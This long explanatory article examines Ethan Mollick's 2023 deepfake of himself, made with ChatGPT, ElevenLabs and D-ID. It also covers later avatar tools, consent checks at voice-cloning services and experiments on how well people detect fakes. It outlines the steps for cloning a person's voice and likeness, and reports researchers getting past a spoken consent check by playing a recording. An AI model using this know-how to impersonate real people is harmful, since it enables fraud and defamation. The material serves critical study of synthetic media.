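# Ethan Mollick's 2023 deepfake of himself and his warnings about synthetic media

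## How Mollick made the fake lecture and what it showed

A deepfake is a video, audio recording or image, made with AI, that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In February 2023 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, made a short deepfake video of himself giving a talk on entrepreneurship. He used commercial AI tools to produce the words, the voice and the moving picture, which cost about $11 in total. He explained the method in *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, and presented the fake alongside a recording of himself giving the same talk.

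Mollick teaches innovation to would-be entrepreneurs and executives. By early 2023 he required his students to use AI and was publishing his own experiments with it. The American public radio network NPR interviewed him about the video the following month, and the Philadelphia station WHYY published the story on its site as *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* (2023). He told NPR that he was "actually pretty pro this technology in a lot of ways", and that he had made the video mostly to see if he could. He published *Co-Intelligence*, a book on working with AI, in April 2024.

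Deepfakes had been in the news for about five years by then, but the tools Mollick used were only months old. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, in November 2022. In January 2023 the startup ElevenLabs had opened public testing of its voice software, which let anyone upload a few minutes of a person's speech and then type words for that voice to speak. ElevenLabs said it had built the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games. On 11 February, the day after Mollick announced his video on Twitter, the Associated Press story *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) reported that within weeks of the software's release, social media users were sharing a fake Bill Gates saying that the COVID-19 vaccine causes AIDS and a fake Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. The feature had been free to anonymous users, but ElevenLabs acknowledged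 a growing number of misuse cases and restricted it to people who gave payment details.

### The three steps

Mollick first asked ChatGPT to write what Professor Ethan Mollick would say about startups, in the first person and with a brief introduction, and he used the answer unedited as his script. Its five short paragraphs gave familiar advice: solve a real problem for customers, expect a long game, find the right team, and learn from mistakes. ChatGPT got his title and history right, and Mollick judged the content "not deep" but "not wrong".

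A language model like the one behind ChatGPT calculates how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is given the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the passage is complete. The probabilities come from training on vast amounts of text from the internet. Mollick is a published academic with a public profile, which probably explains why the biography was accurate. The model would have had much less information to draw on for a person with little presence online.

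Mollick then uploaded two minutes of himself "talking about random things" to ElevenLabs, which took a few seconds to create a voice clone, a computer model of his voice that could speak any text he typed. When he pasted in the script, the clone read it with breaths and pauses. The audio also had a realistic background sound because he had recorded the sample on a lower-quality microphone. He noted that one of ElevenLabs' ready-made voices read the script better, and with more emotion, than his clone.

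*Voice Cloning*, a research survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), describes the three main parts of software that turns text into speech. Text analysis converts the writing into linguistic features, such as how to pronounce each word and where the stress should fall. An acoustic model then predicts the pitch, rhythm and loudness of the speech, as well as the timbre that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. Finally, a vocoder turns those predictions into a sound wave. Cloning mostly changes the acoustic modelling stage. Engineers can either train the model further on recordings of the target speaker, or leave it as it is and add a component that extracts the characteristics of a voice from a short clip and uses them to steer the output.

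ElevenLabs sells both instant and professional voice cloning. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, the instant service uses the customer's recording as a reference while generating speech, without changing the underlying model. The professional service retrains the model on about half an hour of audio or more, which usually takes three to six hours. Mollick waited only a few seconds, which suggests he used the instant service. Instant clones made from calm speech tend to struggle to express strong feeling, which fits what he heard.

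In the last step, Mollick gave a single photograph and the cloned audio to D-ID, a service that makes a still image of a face appear to speak. The video was ready in two minutes. Photo animation of this sort generally works by splitting the audio into very short slices, predicting the position of the lips and jaw for each slice, and redrawing the photograph to match, frame by frame. Blinks and small head movements come from patterns learned from footage of other people, since one photograph doesn't show how its subject moves.

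### Cost, time and quality

The accounts of what all this took do not quite agree.

| | Introduction to the post | Body of the post | NPR interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice sample | 60 seconds | Two minutes | One minute |
| Time | "A matter of minutes" | A few seconds for the voice, two minutes for the video | Eight minutes |
| Cost | "A few cheap AI tools" | $5 for the voice, $5.99 a month for the video | $11 |

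Mollick's two fees, $5 and $5.99, came to $10.99, which NPR rounded up to $11. He mentions no charge for ChatGPT. The D-ID fee covered a month's access, so a second video that month would have cost less. D-ID had introduced that price only two months earlier, in *A Studio Plan for Every Budget* (2022), for customers who were just starting or expected to make few videos. Still, $11 was not the lowest possible price in February 2023. Lajka reported that the Associated Press used a free model to imitate the voices of the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes.

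Mollick most likely thought 60 seconds of speech was enough for the voice sample but uploaded two minutes. His remark to NPR about "a minute of me talking about some unrelated topic like cheese" came some weeks later and may be a loose recollection. The eight-minute total is plausible, since two minutes of recording and two of processing leave four for the script, the uploads and the typing. Neither Mollick nor NPR specified whether it includes signing up for the services. These details matter little, because anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published a minute or two of usable speech.

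The more important disagreement is about how convincing the fake was. Mollick called the results "mind-blowing, even if they're not completely convincing". He wrote that the voice "(hopefully) won't fool anyone yet" and that the video was "hopefully still obviously a fake". NPR's reporter noticed the stiff delivery and odd mouth movements, but thought that a viewer who did not know Mollick well "probably wouldn't think twice". Mollick may have been thinking of his newsletter's readers, who knew the video was fake and had the real man alongside for comparison, while NPR's reporter was thinking of someone who came across it on LinkedIn, where Mollick had also posted it. Both judgments are impressions, and Mollick's repeated "hopefully" suggests that he was unsure of his.

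### What a single case can show

Mollick's video showed that in February 2023 a person could make a talking likeness of a real individual in minutes, for $11 or less, without a film crew, programming or editing skills. A single example is enough to show that this was possible. Mollick had more practice with AI products than most people, so a beginner might have needed longer, but the work consisted of typing a request, uploading files and waiting.

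Mollick's demonstration is much weaker evidence about deception, because nobody showed the video to viewers who did not know it was fake and counted how many believed it. He also reports only one attempt, with one face and one voice, so his report does not show how often the method fails. A calm talk in English to a fixed camera was probably an easy case. ElevenLabs warns that instant clones can be inaccurate for unusual voices and for accents that were rare in the training data.

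Mollick also cooperated in making the fake, supplying his own photograph and recording his own voice. An impostor has to find material and may have to get past a check that the speaker has consented. Mollick would have passed any such check honestly, so his experience doesn't show how well one would stop an impostor. The fakes of Gates and Watson from the same weeks are some evidence of what an impostor can do, since neither of them had cooperated, but celebrities, unlike most people, have hours of clean recordings in public.

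More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove these limits. Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled*, made realistic deepfakes with Runway, Rope and ElevenLabs, which are all inexpensive and easy to use. Their work confirms that Mollick's result did not depend on one particular combination of products. Experiments with audiences are needed to measure how often such fakes succeed.

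### The 2024 avatar and the text-to-video forecast

Mollick repeated the exercise in January 2024, in One Useful Thing's *Signs and Portents*. This time he used one company, HeyGen, and gave it 30 seconds of video and 30 seconds of his voice. A couple of minutes later he had an avatar, a reusable video likeness that would deliver any script in his cloned voice and, he wrote, "in any language".

The 2023 software worked from a photograph, so it had to generate all of Mollick's movements. HeyGen's worked from a filmed clip and could reuse real ones. The avatar reached out to adjust the microphone as he had done in the clip, while the software replaced his mouth movements and blinking to fit the new words. Because the avatar could speak other languages, an impersonator no longer had to share a language with the audience. ("Any" language was an overstatement, as HeyGen's top plans now cover about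 175 languages and dialects.) Mollick gave no price this time and again tested no viewers, but he dropped the hedges of the year before and told readers to agree on a secret family password.

In his first post, in February 2023, Mollick also predicted that over the next year it would "become easy to create and edit videos with text prompts alone", as it already was with still images. His own survey of the field in January 2024 does not show that this had happened. Its images came from prompts typed into Midjourney, but its video started from a filmed clip. This is weak evidence, because Mollick was illustrating deepfakes rather than reviewing video generators, and "easy" is vague.

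By the end of 2025, it was clear that Mollick had the direction right, but the evidence for his one-year timetable is weak. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Lyu (2026), a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies synthetic media, described a routine in which a user states an idea, a chatbot drafts the script, and a generator such as OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3 produces polished video with sound within minutes. Witcoff (2026), in *January 2026 product release*, presented a HeyGen tool that plans a whole video from a description and revises the plan when the user types an instruction such as "make scene 3 shorter". Besides a typed prompt, a deepfake of a private individual still requires a picture of the face and a sample of the voice, which HeyGen's tool takes from a recording.

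### Prices, samples and consent checks since 2023

Voice cloning costs about the same as when Mollick paid $5 for it. ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* lists the cheapest plan that includes it at $1 for the first month and $6 a month after that. Video has become cheaper. The free plan in HeyGen's *The leading platform for AI video generation* includes one custom avatar, one voice clone and three videos a month of up to a minute each. Those videos carry a watermark, which a $29-a-month subscription removes. A clip of the kind Mollick made for $11 is therefore free if the maker accepts the watermark.

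The sample length needed has changed differently for avatars and voices. HeyGen's Avatar V, introduced in spring 2026, learns a person's gestures and expressions from 15 seconds of video, half the length used in Mollick's second experiment. For a voice, ElevenLabs accepts as little as ten seconds of audio but still recommends one to two minutes, the range Mollick reported in 2023. Lyu says a few seconds are enough for a convincing clone. The two figures need not conflict, because ElevenLabs is advising customers on how to get a reliably good copy, while Lyu is describing what the technology can do.

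Consent checks started from almost nothing and have changed the most. ElevenLabs' first safeguard was to require payment details, which might help to identify a culprit afterwards but did not establish whose voice a customer had uploaded. Two years later, researchers at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, took publicly available audio of one of their colleagues and tried to clone the voice on six free or low-cost services. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo produced a clone and required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the researchers had the right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a set phrase first. Four of the six services asked for only a name or an email address to open an account.

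Even the spoken checks varied in effectiveness. Resemble AI required live speech, but according to NBC Miami the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Only Descript's check, which required a specific statement of consent, held up reasonably well, and a clone made on another service could in principle defeat it. The test covered six services and one voice, which is too few to estimate a general rate. But unlike Mollick's demonstration, it used recordings that any stranger could have found.

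Several companies have since tightened their rules, or say they have. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company is replacing the customer's bare assertion with a single-use phrase that the speaker must read aloud, and it compares that reading with the voice in the sample. D-ID, which animated Mollick's photograph in 2023, now also offers voice cloning and requires spoken consent within the audio file. HeyGen is stricter. Under its *Recording your Consent Video*, the person whose likeness the customer wants must read a supplied text live on camera, and the company rejects footage of a screen or of a different person. Only its largest customers may upload the statement as a file.

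ElevenLabs' policy is less clear. In one place the company says that both its instant and its professional clones involve a voice check. ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* describes the check only for professional clones, as do the company's help pages. The instant service matters here because it is quick, cheap and almost certainly the one Mollick used. The company also concedes that its check can confirm that a customer was present and taking part, but not that the uploaded recording is of that customer. All of these are companies' descriptions of their own products, and Consumer Reports' test predates most of them. The checks also bind only the companies that adopt them. Free models that clone voices were already available in February 2023, and by January 2024, as Mollick noted in One Useful Thing, they could run on a home computer.

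## What Mollick warned about and who repeated it

Mollick's first post was mostly instructions, with only a few sentences about the dangers. "I don't have any deep insights into what all of this means," he wrote in February 2023. He then told readers they "probably shouldn't trust any video or audio recording ever again". He also saw good uses for realistic avatars, such as customer support and personal tutoring, and hoped the benefits would outweigh the harm.

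By the time he spoke to NPR in March, Mollick was worried about society as a whole. "I think people aren't worried enough about this," he said in the interview, which WHYY republished. He thought society was not ready for "being able to spoof people at scale", and it seemed new to him that someone could do it "for anyone". He said the "cat has come out of the bag" and did not expect the technology to go away.

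In January 2024, after making his second likeness, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that "you really can't trust what you see or hear anymore". He now considered the change irreversible. Open-source models, which are free to use and modify, could already fake voices and photographs on a home computer, so halting AI development would not get rid of them. He expected many more realistic fake images, especially with elections coming in many countries, and predicted that almost every area of information security would change within a year. AI could already solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, and write convincing emails that trick people into clicking malicious links. He advised families to choose a secret password so that relatives could prove who they were.

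### What NPR added

NPR reporter Shannon Bond combined Mollick's remarks with material from other people, so readers can easily credit him with more than he said. Bond's reporting supplied the examples of scammers posing as relatives in a crisis, a fake video of President Biden announcing a military draft, and pro-China accounts sharing news clips with AI-generated presenters.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, gave the starkest warning about misinformation. He feared that a bad actor could automate the writing of millions or even billions of plausible false stories. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, explained why language models would suit propagandists. Bond wrote that Mollick shared the worry about propaganda but did not quote him on it. Bond also noted that researchers had not yet found an influence operation that used AI-generated text.

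### Claims, forecasts and advice

Mollick's claims about what the tools could do were the best supported of his warnings. The tools could indeed be used on people who were not famous. *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (Overton, 2023), given to a House of Representatives subcommittee in November 2023, describes a case from the same month as Mollick's video. High school students in Putnam County, New York, made a deepfake of a local middle school principal making racist remarks about Black students and threatening to bring a machine gun to school. The district disciplined the students, but the sheriff's office found that they had committed no crime.

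His warning about "any" video overstated what the technology could do at the time. In *Testimony of Sam Gregory, Executive Director, WITNESS*, Gregory (2023) told the same subcommittee that voice clones and animated photographs were widely available. But most people still lacked the skills and resources to fake a complex scene or produce a truly convincing face swap. Generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 have since brought the technology closer to what Mollick described. His phrase "at scale" was an inference from the one video he had made, of himself. The low price suggests that someone could make many, but a scammer also has to collect recordings, reach victims and get paid.

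The forecasts are harder to assess because they are vague. In 2023 Mollick wrote that the consequences were "likely to be huge", without giving a date or a measure. In 2024 he predicted that information security would be "altered" within a year, but that word could describe almost any change. He opened the same post with Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He used it to explain why companies were slow to adopt AI, but did not apply it to his prediction about security.

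Specialists shared Mollick's view that the change was irreversible. Doermann, a computer scientist who had started a US defence research programme on detecting manipulated media, described a contest between the makers and detectors of fakes in *Statement for the Record* (2023). He thought that, in terms of harm, "this is a race we will likely never win". Another witness, Mounir Ibrahim of the image-verification company Truepic, was a little more hopeful. Nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded, but Ibrahim argued that safeguards on more models would push bad actors towards ones that were harder to use (House Oversight Committee, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, transcript, 2024).

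Mollick's advice that families agree on a password is more useful than his advice to distrust every recording. A password works however good the fake is, because the listener doesn't have to judge the voice, but it only helps people who agreed on it in advance and can question each other during the call. Courts and newsrooms can't practically distrust every recording, and doing so would help anyone with something to hide. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the name "liar's dividend" for the problem that people caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake, because everyone knows that fakes exist. In a passage that Overton quoted, they argued that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. Gregory reported that the liar's dividend was the most common problem in the suspected deepfakes that WITNESS, a human rights organisation,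 had analysed. WITNESS sees an unusual selection of cases, so this may not hold elsewhere.

One of Mollick's readers raised the same problem in the comments on One Useful Thing. A politician shown on the news soliciting a prostitute could say that AI had made the footage, and viewers would have no way to tell. The reader suggested that cameras should add a cryptographic signature to each image as they take it. Truepic already sells a similar tool, which attaches the time, date and location to a file when it is captured. Gregory supported giving people information about how a recording was made, but warned that it does not prove the content true. Relying on it could also discredit citizen journalists who cannot safely use such tools. Checking where a recording came from is still a better rule than trusting nothing.

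Mollick was enthusiastic about AI. His January 2024 post covered deepfakes, but much of the rest was about AI's benefits. He described a trial he had helped to run at Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants using the language model GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. He also reported early signs that AI tutoring improved students' maths. He discussed AI's effects on both work and trust in a McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, *Forward Thinking on the brave new world of generative AI*. His enthusiasm makes the warnings a little more credible, since he had no obvious reason to make AI look bad. But his field is innovation and management, and he was an informed observer of fraud and propaganda rather than a specialist.

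### One NPR story and its copies

Bond's story ran on NPR's *Morning Edition* on 23 March 2023. Three days later, the host Miles Parks interviewed her about deepfakes (NPR, 2023). Parks, who had covered several elections, pointed out that experts warned about deepfakes every time, yet deepfakes had never become "a big deal". Bond replied that the tools were now better and, crucially, that ordinary internet users could get them as apps. Mollick's video had illustrated the same point.

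Most of the other coverage republished the same NPR story. Besides WHYY, at least four NPR member stations ran it: WGCU (2023) in Florida, MPR News in Minnesota, WBUR in Boston and LAist in Los Angeles. The International Society for Presence Research, an academic group, reposted it in May. Two associations' newsletters printed the opening paragraphs on 24 March with a link to NPR. These eight appearances of one report show how widely NPR distributes its journalism, but they don't independently confirm anything Mollick said.

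Mollick's warning also appears in Penn Today's *Levi’s newest ‘diverse’ model doesn’t exist in the flesh*, a short notice of a Miami Herald article about the clothing company's AI-generated models. According to the notice, Mollick thinks the public is unprepared for the effects of "being able to spoof people at scale". The wording is so close to his NPR quotation that the Herald probably took it from there. The warning fit the story poorly, because Mollick had been talking about imitating real people and the Levi's models did not exist.

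Daniel Christian's education blog reprinted the opening of Mollick's newsletter post, and some readers followed the post's instructions themselves. Most other accounts of the 2023 video came from one NPR story.

Marketing AI Institute's *The Terrifying New Power of Deepfakes* called Mollick's 2024 avatar "nearly indistinguishable" from the real Mollick and quoted his line about no longer trusting what you see or hear. That judgment applies to a likeness built from filmed footage, not to the animated photograph of 2023.

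### The congressional hearing

Mollick had no visible influence on the November 2023 hearing, even though the witnesses spent much of it on how cheap and easy deepfakes had become. Neither his name nor NPR's story about him appears in the transcript or in the written testimony of Overton, Doermann and Gregory, although Overton and Gregory each supplied about 60 footnotes. Gregory cited a different NPR story by Bond, about computer-generated faces on LinkedIn profiles. Scholars or officials may have cited Mollick elsewhere.

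The subcommittee heard his main points anyway. Gregory told its members that one minute of audio was enough to fake a voice, the same amount Mollick had mentioned to NPR. Doermann said that anyone could download the software and run it on an ordinary laptop. The witnesses had their own evidence for these claims, which suggests Mollick had popularised what specialists already knew.

They also discussed sexual deepfakes at length, which Mollick did not mention in either post or in the remarks NPR quoted. Overton testified that pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online and that 99% of it featured women. Those figures came from a report by the company Home Security Heroes. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited a different study's figure of 96% for non-consensual pornography. Mollick's advice does little for these victims. As Gregory told the subcommittee, whether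 such a video is real often doesn't matter, because it does harm in other ways.

### Other people who cloned themselves

Mishra (2023) came closest to repeating Mollick's experiment, four days before the NPR story. In *Using AI to digitally clone myself (AKA creating a Puny-Punya)*, Mishra, an education professor at Arizona State University, used the same three products to make a video introducing a discussion of generative AI that he would miss because he was travelling. He had read Mollick's newsletter and called the post "A quick and easy guide", with "easy" in place of "sobering". The slip was understandable, since the post was a tutorial as well as a warning. Mollick had defended publishing the steps by saying that the method was no secret.

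The method worked for Mishra, but less well. ElevenLabs removed almost all traces of his Indian accent, and he thought anyone who knew his voice would notice at once. This fits the company's warning about less common accents. Mishra also made a low-resolution copy and found it more believable than the sharp one, perhaps because the graininess hid the glitches. If he was right, a fake would be more convincing as a small, compressed clip on a phone than as a high-quality video, but he was judging by eye.

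One of Mollick's readers reported making a similar video in about 20 minutes and thought it would convince someone who saw it on Zoom without paying close attention. Another reader could easily tell the fake Mollick from the real one, but had seen many of his videos.

Later in 2023, the technology reporter Ina Fried tried HeyGen for the Axios article *How to create your own personal deepfake* and showed the result to friends and family.

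| | Mollick | Mishra | Fried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A photograph and one or two minutes of speech | A photograph and two to three minutes of speech | Two minutes of video, plus a consent video |
| Cost | About $11 | $1, in a sale | $199 for the avatar, plus a subscription |
| Time | Eight minutes | About 30 minutes | Under five minutes for a clip, once the avatar was ready |
| Verdict | "Not completely convincing" | "Sort of weird" | "Convincing and creepy", according to friends and family |

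Mishra's half hour included opening the accounts and taking the photograph, so NPR's figure of eight minutes for Mollick probably left those steps out. Fried paid far more because HeyGen built the avatar from filmed footage, while an avatar made from a photograph was free. Fried still had to type "Eena Freed" to make the avatar pronounce the name correctly, and needed a couple of attempts to get a good clip.

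Like Mollick, Fried expected that anything AI could do with safeguards would soon be available without them. Fried also asked who would own an employee's avatar, a question Mollick had not raised. An employer with the rights to an avatar could make videos of the employee saying whatever the company wanted.

Others also noticed how cheap deepfakes had become. In February, the Associated Press had imitated actors' voices with a free model. *Making Deepfakes Gets Cheaper and Easier Thanks to A.I.* (Thompson, 2023), published in the New York Times on 12 March, described a fake TikTok advertisement in which the podcaster Joe Rogan and a guest promoted a "libido-boosting" coffee. Mollick contributed a single video for which AI produced the script, the voice and the picture, and he published the steps and the price. Because he copied only himself, he could do this without wronging anyone, and other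 people could easily try it on themselves.

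## Experiments on making deepfakes and on telling them from real people

Researchers have run experiments on two questions that Mollick, Mishra and Fried did not answer: whether a beginner could do the same, and how often strangers would believe the result.

### Beginners with two hours to make a fake

Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, recruited people through a university mailing list. Participants' computing experience ranged from an introductory course to machine learning, but only three of the 39 who took part had tried to make a deepfake before. Each had two hours to make one of the researchers, Kevin, appear to say a sentence announcing that the video was a deepfake. They could use three hours of video of Kevin and a six-second clip of someone else speaking the sentence.

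In the first session, participants chose their own tools. Nine of the 39 (23.1%) produced a fake with both picture and sound, and about half produced neither. For a second session, the researchers supplied two free programs, one to clone the voice and one to match Kevin's lips to it, with tutorials for both. This time 17 of 29 participants (58.6%) succeeded. Finding the right tool was evidently part of the difficulty, but other differences between the sessions may also have raised the success rate. The 29 had already practised in the first session, and the ten who dropped out may have been the least able or least interested.

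"Success" meant only that a participant had used deepfake software to make and combine the two parts. Five examiners, who knew that the videos might be fake, judged all of them fake. The second batch was better, and the examiners saw no distortion with the sound off, but they thought the voice only vaguely resembled Kevin's and noticed that the lips were slightly out of sync. They apparently saw no genuine clips of Kevin for comparison, so an examiner who called everything fake would have had a perfect score.

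These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The most common request for help in the first session was about debugging code, which Mollick never had to do. Newer generators automate more of the process. For a test called *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of people addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They made about two thirds of the clips from a written description alone and the rest by continuing from one frame of a real video. The fastest free model took about three minutes to make a five-second clip, though on an expensive data-centre graphics card. Repeating the novice study with current products would probably produce many more successes.

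### Cloned voices

Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned the voice of a professor at their own university. They needed about three hours of recordings, compared with Mollick's two minutes. They played 21 clips, some real and some fake, to 102 people. The fakes included the professor asking someone to enter an A+ as a grade.

The researchers write in their abstract that on average only 37% of people could tell the real voice from the fake. In the detailed results, 37% is the share of deepfakes that listeners detected, and listeners were right 43% of the time when genuine clips are included. These percentages leave out "no idea" answers and give hesitant ones half weight, but a simple majority vote of the listeners did no better, getting only 8 of the 21 clips right.

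That is worse than guessing, which suggests that listeners relied on a misleading clue. The researchers had added noise, reverberation and other effects because the genuine clips were recorded with a professional microphone and would otherwise have stood out. Some participants said they judged the clips by noise and tinny sound. The low score may therefore be partly due to how the researchers prepared the clips, as well as to the quality of the clone.

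The best evidence on the kind of voice clone Mollick made comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used ElevenLabs' instant service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, then asked two groups of listeners different questions.

The first group, of 304 people, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some of the voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same person" about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener gave that answer only 11% of the time, so listeners were not simply saying "same" to everything.

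The other group, of 300 people, heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Someone answering a call from a relative is usually doing something closer to the first task, recognising a voice without asking whether a computer made it. The 80% figure is therefore probably more relevant to impersonation, although these listeners were comparing strangers' voices.

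Listeners were better at telling real voices from cloned ones when clips were longer and when the speaker was not reading from a script. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though Barrington and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of spontaneity and length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. A second experiment, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also used cheap cloning from small samples, and its listeners leaned towards calling the clones human.

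### Videos of people speaking

Fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether a fake had fooled them.

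Viewers did worse on the newer DF26 clips. An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes. Shykula and colleagues describe the second figure as barely above chance, which slightly overstates how badly viewers did. Viewers called 24% of the real clips fake, so if they had seen no difference between real and fake clips, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake too, rather than 52.6%.

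When the free model LTX 2.3 continued a video from a real first frame, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate for genuine footage, so they apparently noticed no difference. They did little better with the other two models that worked from a real frame, calling those clips fake 34% and 46% of the time. Viewers caught 80% of the clips made with SadTalker, an older program for animating a photograph, although that figure comes from only 61 answers. Mollick's hope that his 2023 video was "obviously a fake" may have been reasonable then, but it would be a poor assumption about a video made now.

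The DF26 clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so viewers could not check whether the lips matched the words or whether the voice sounded right. Both had been weak points in the novices' fakes. The test therefore shows how convincing the moving picture has become, which is only part of a successful impersonation. Software did not reliably spot the fakes. Shykula and colleagues tried nine detection programs trained on older fakes. Given one fake and one real clip, the best program rated the fake as more suspicious only about 70% of the time.

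Results also vary a great deal with the material. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged historical, film and nature footage. They recognised 43% of the clips made from text and 79% of those made from a still image, and they mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. Image-based clips were the easiest to catch in this study but among the hardest in DF26. The experiments used different footage and a different mix of generators, and no single percentage describes how well people detect "AI video".

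### What laboratory listening leaves out

Most of these participants knew that some clips were fake and only had to look for them, unlike a person whose daughter seems to be calling from a police station. Barrington and colleagues note that people may pay less attention to the voice in real life and be easier to fool. Barnekow and colleagues note that time pressure and fraudsters' other tricks may have the same effect. People would therefore probably detect fewer fakes in an urgent call than in the laboratory.

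A poor phone line makes it even harder to tell a cloned voice from a real one, because it can hide a clone's flaws and make a genuine caller sound strange. Listeners in the Barrington study did not hear the clips over a phone line, although some recordings had audible background noise. Barrington and colleagues advise listeners to ignore background noise, because many participants relied on it but it did not affect how well they did.

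The evidence is mixed on whether people are better at detecting fakes of a voice they know. In the German study, students who knew the professor from online lectures detected 55% of the fakes, and those who knew him in person detected 63%. His colleagues detected only 27%, no better than a group made up largely of people who had never heard him. The students were younger, worked with computers and may have been more motivated, and any of these differences could explain why they did better than the colleagues.

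Viewers were more likely to accept clips of celebrities they knew well as real. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), which used older fakes, participants wrongly rejected about 10% of genuine clips of familiar celebrities and 28% of those of less familiar ones. But they were also worse at spotting fakes of the familiar celebrities. If the same is true of relatives' voices, which the experiment did not test, a parent would be more likely to accept both their child's real voice and a clone of it.

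Unlike a participant in a laboratory experiment, a listener in real life can also consider whether the request makes sense, ask about something only the real person would know, or hang up and call back.

### Doubting genuine recordings

Mollick's advice to distrust every recording could add to the liar's dividend, the benefit people get from falsely calling real evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested for this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

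When the scandal was reported in writing, falsely calling the story fake raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, a moderate effect for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal with no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial. Calling the story fake worked better than apologising but not significantly better than a plain denial, so the liar's dividend may come less from deepfakes than from the long-standing advantage of denying things.

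It mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found an effect, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the version that blamed opponents. That test took place just after the November 2022 elections, so high partisan feeling may explain the result. Growing awareness of deepfakes may also explain it, since only 8% of participants had never heard of them by then, down from 22% in February 2021. All five experiments predate Mollick's video and the cheap tools that made it possible, so the reassuring result for video may not have lasted. Schiff and colleagues did not test audio on its own.

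A case from Sudan gives some idea of how people judge such claims outside a survey. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a recording that investigators found to be authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most people who commented on his post did not believe him. They pointed to the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, which they thought AI could not imitate at the time. That argument is weaker now, and a cloned voice can also read out jokes that a person has written.

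Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed participants a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. Placing a general warning about deepfakes above the clip raised the share who thought it was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. In a companion experiment with an actor playing a politician, the warning made people more suspicious of both the real and the faked video, and did not help them tell the two apart. Ternovski and colleagues ran both experiments in 2020 and placed the warning directly above the video, so a newsletter read weeks earlier could have a much smaller effect.

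Later work suggests that the wording of a warning matters. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a general warning did not make people more likely to call a fake confession fake, though it did make them think the person less guilty. A specific warning that the video was a deepfake convinced more people, but some of those who believed the warning were still influenced by the confession. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips about particular visual flaws helped people detect fake still images without making them more suspicious of authentic ones. Such tips will need replacing as generators stop making those mistakes, but they are still better advice than telling people to trust nothing.

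### Listening harder or asking for a password

General suspicion also fails because most calls are genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a listener flags 60% of clones and 10% of real callers. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are clones and 99,900 are genuine. The listener flags 60 clones and misses 40, but also flags 9,990 real people, so only 60 of the 10,050 flagged calls, about 0.6%, are fake.

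The table compares this listener with some alternatives. The password row assumes that 5% of genuine callers forget the password and 1% of impostors have obtained it. Both rates are invented, like the 1 in 1,000.

| Method, for 100,000 calls | Clones flagged, out of 100 | Genuine callers flagged | Share of flagged calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust every call | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
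| Listener in the example | 60 | 9,990 | 0.6% |
| Listener who catches 90% of clones | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Listener with the error rates in Barrington and colleagues | 61 | About 32,600 | 0.2% |
| Password | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

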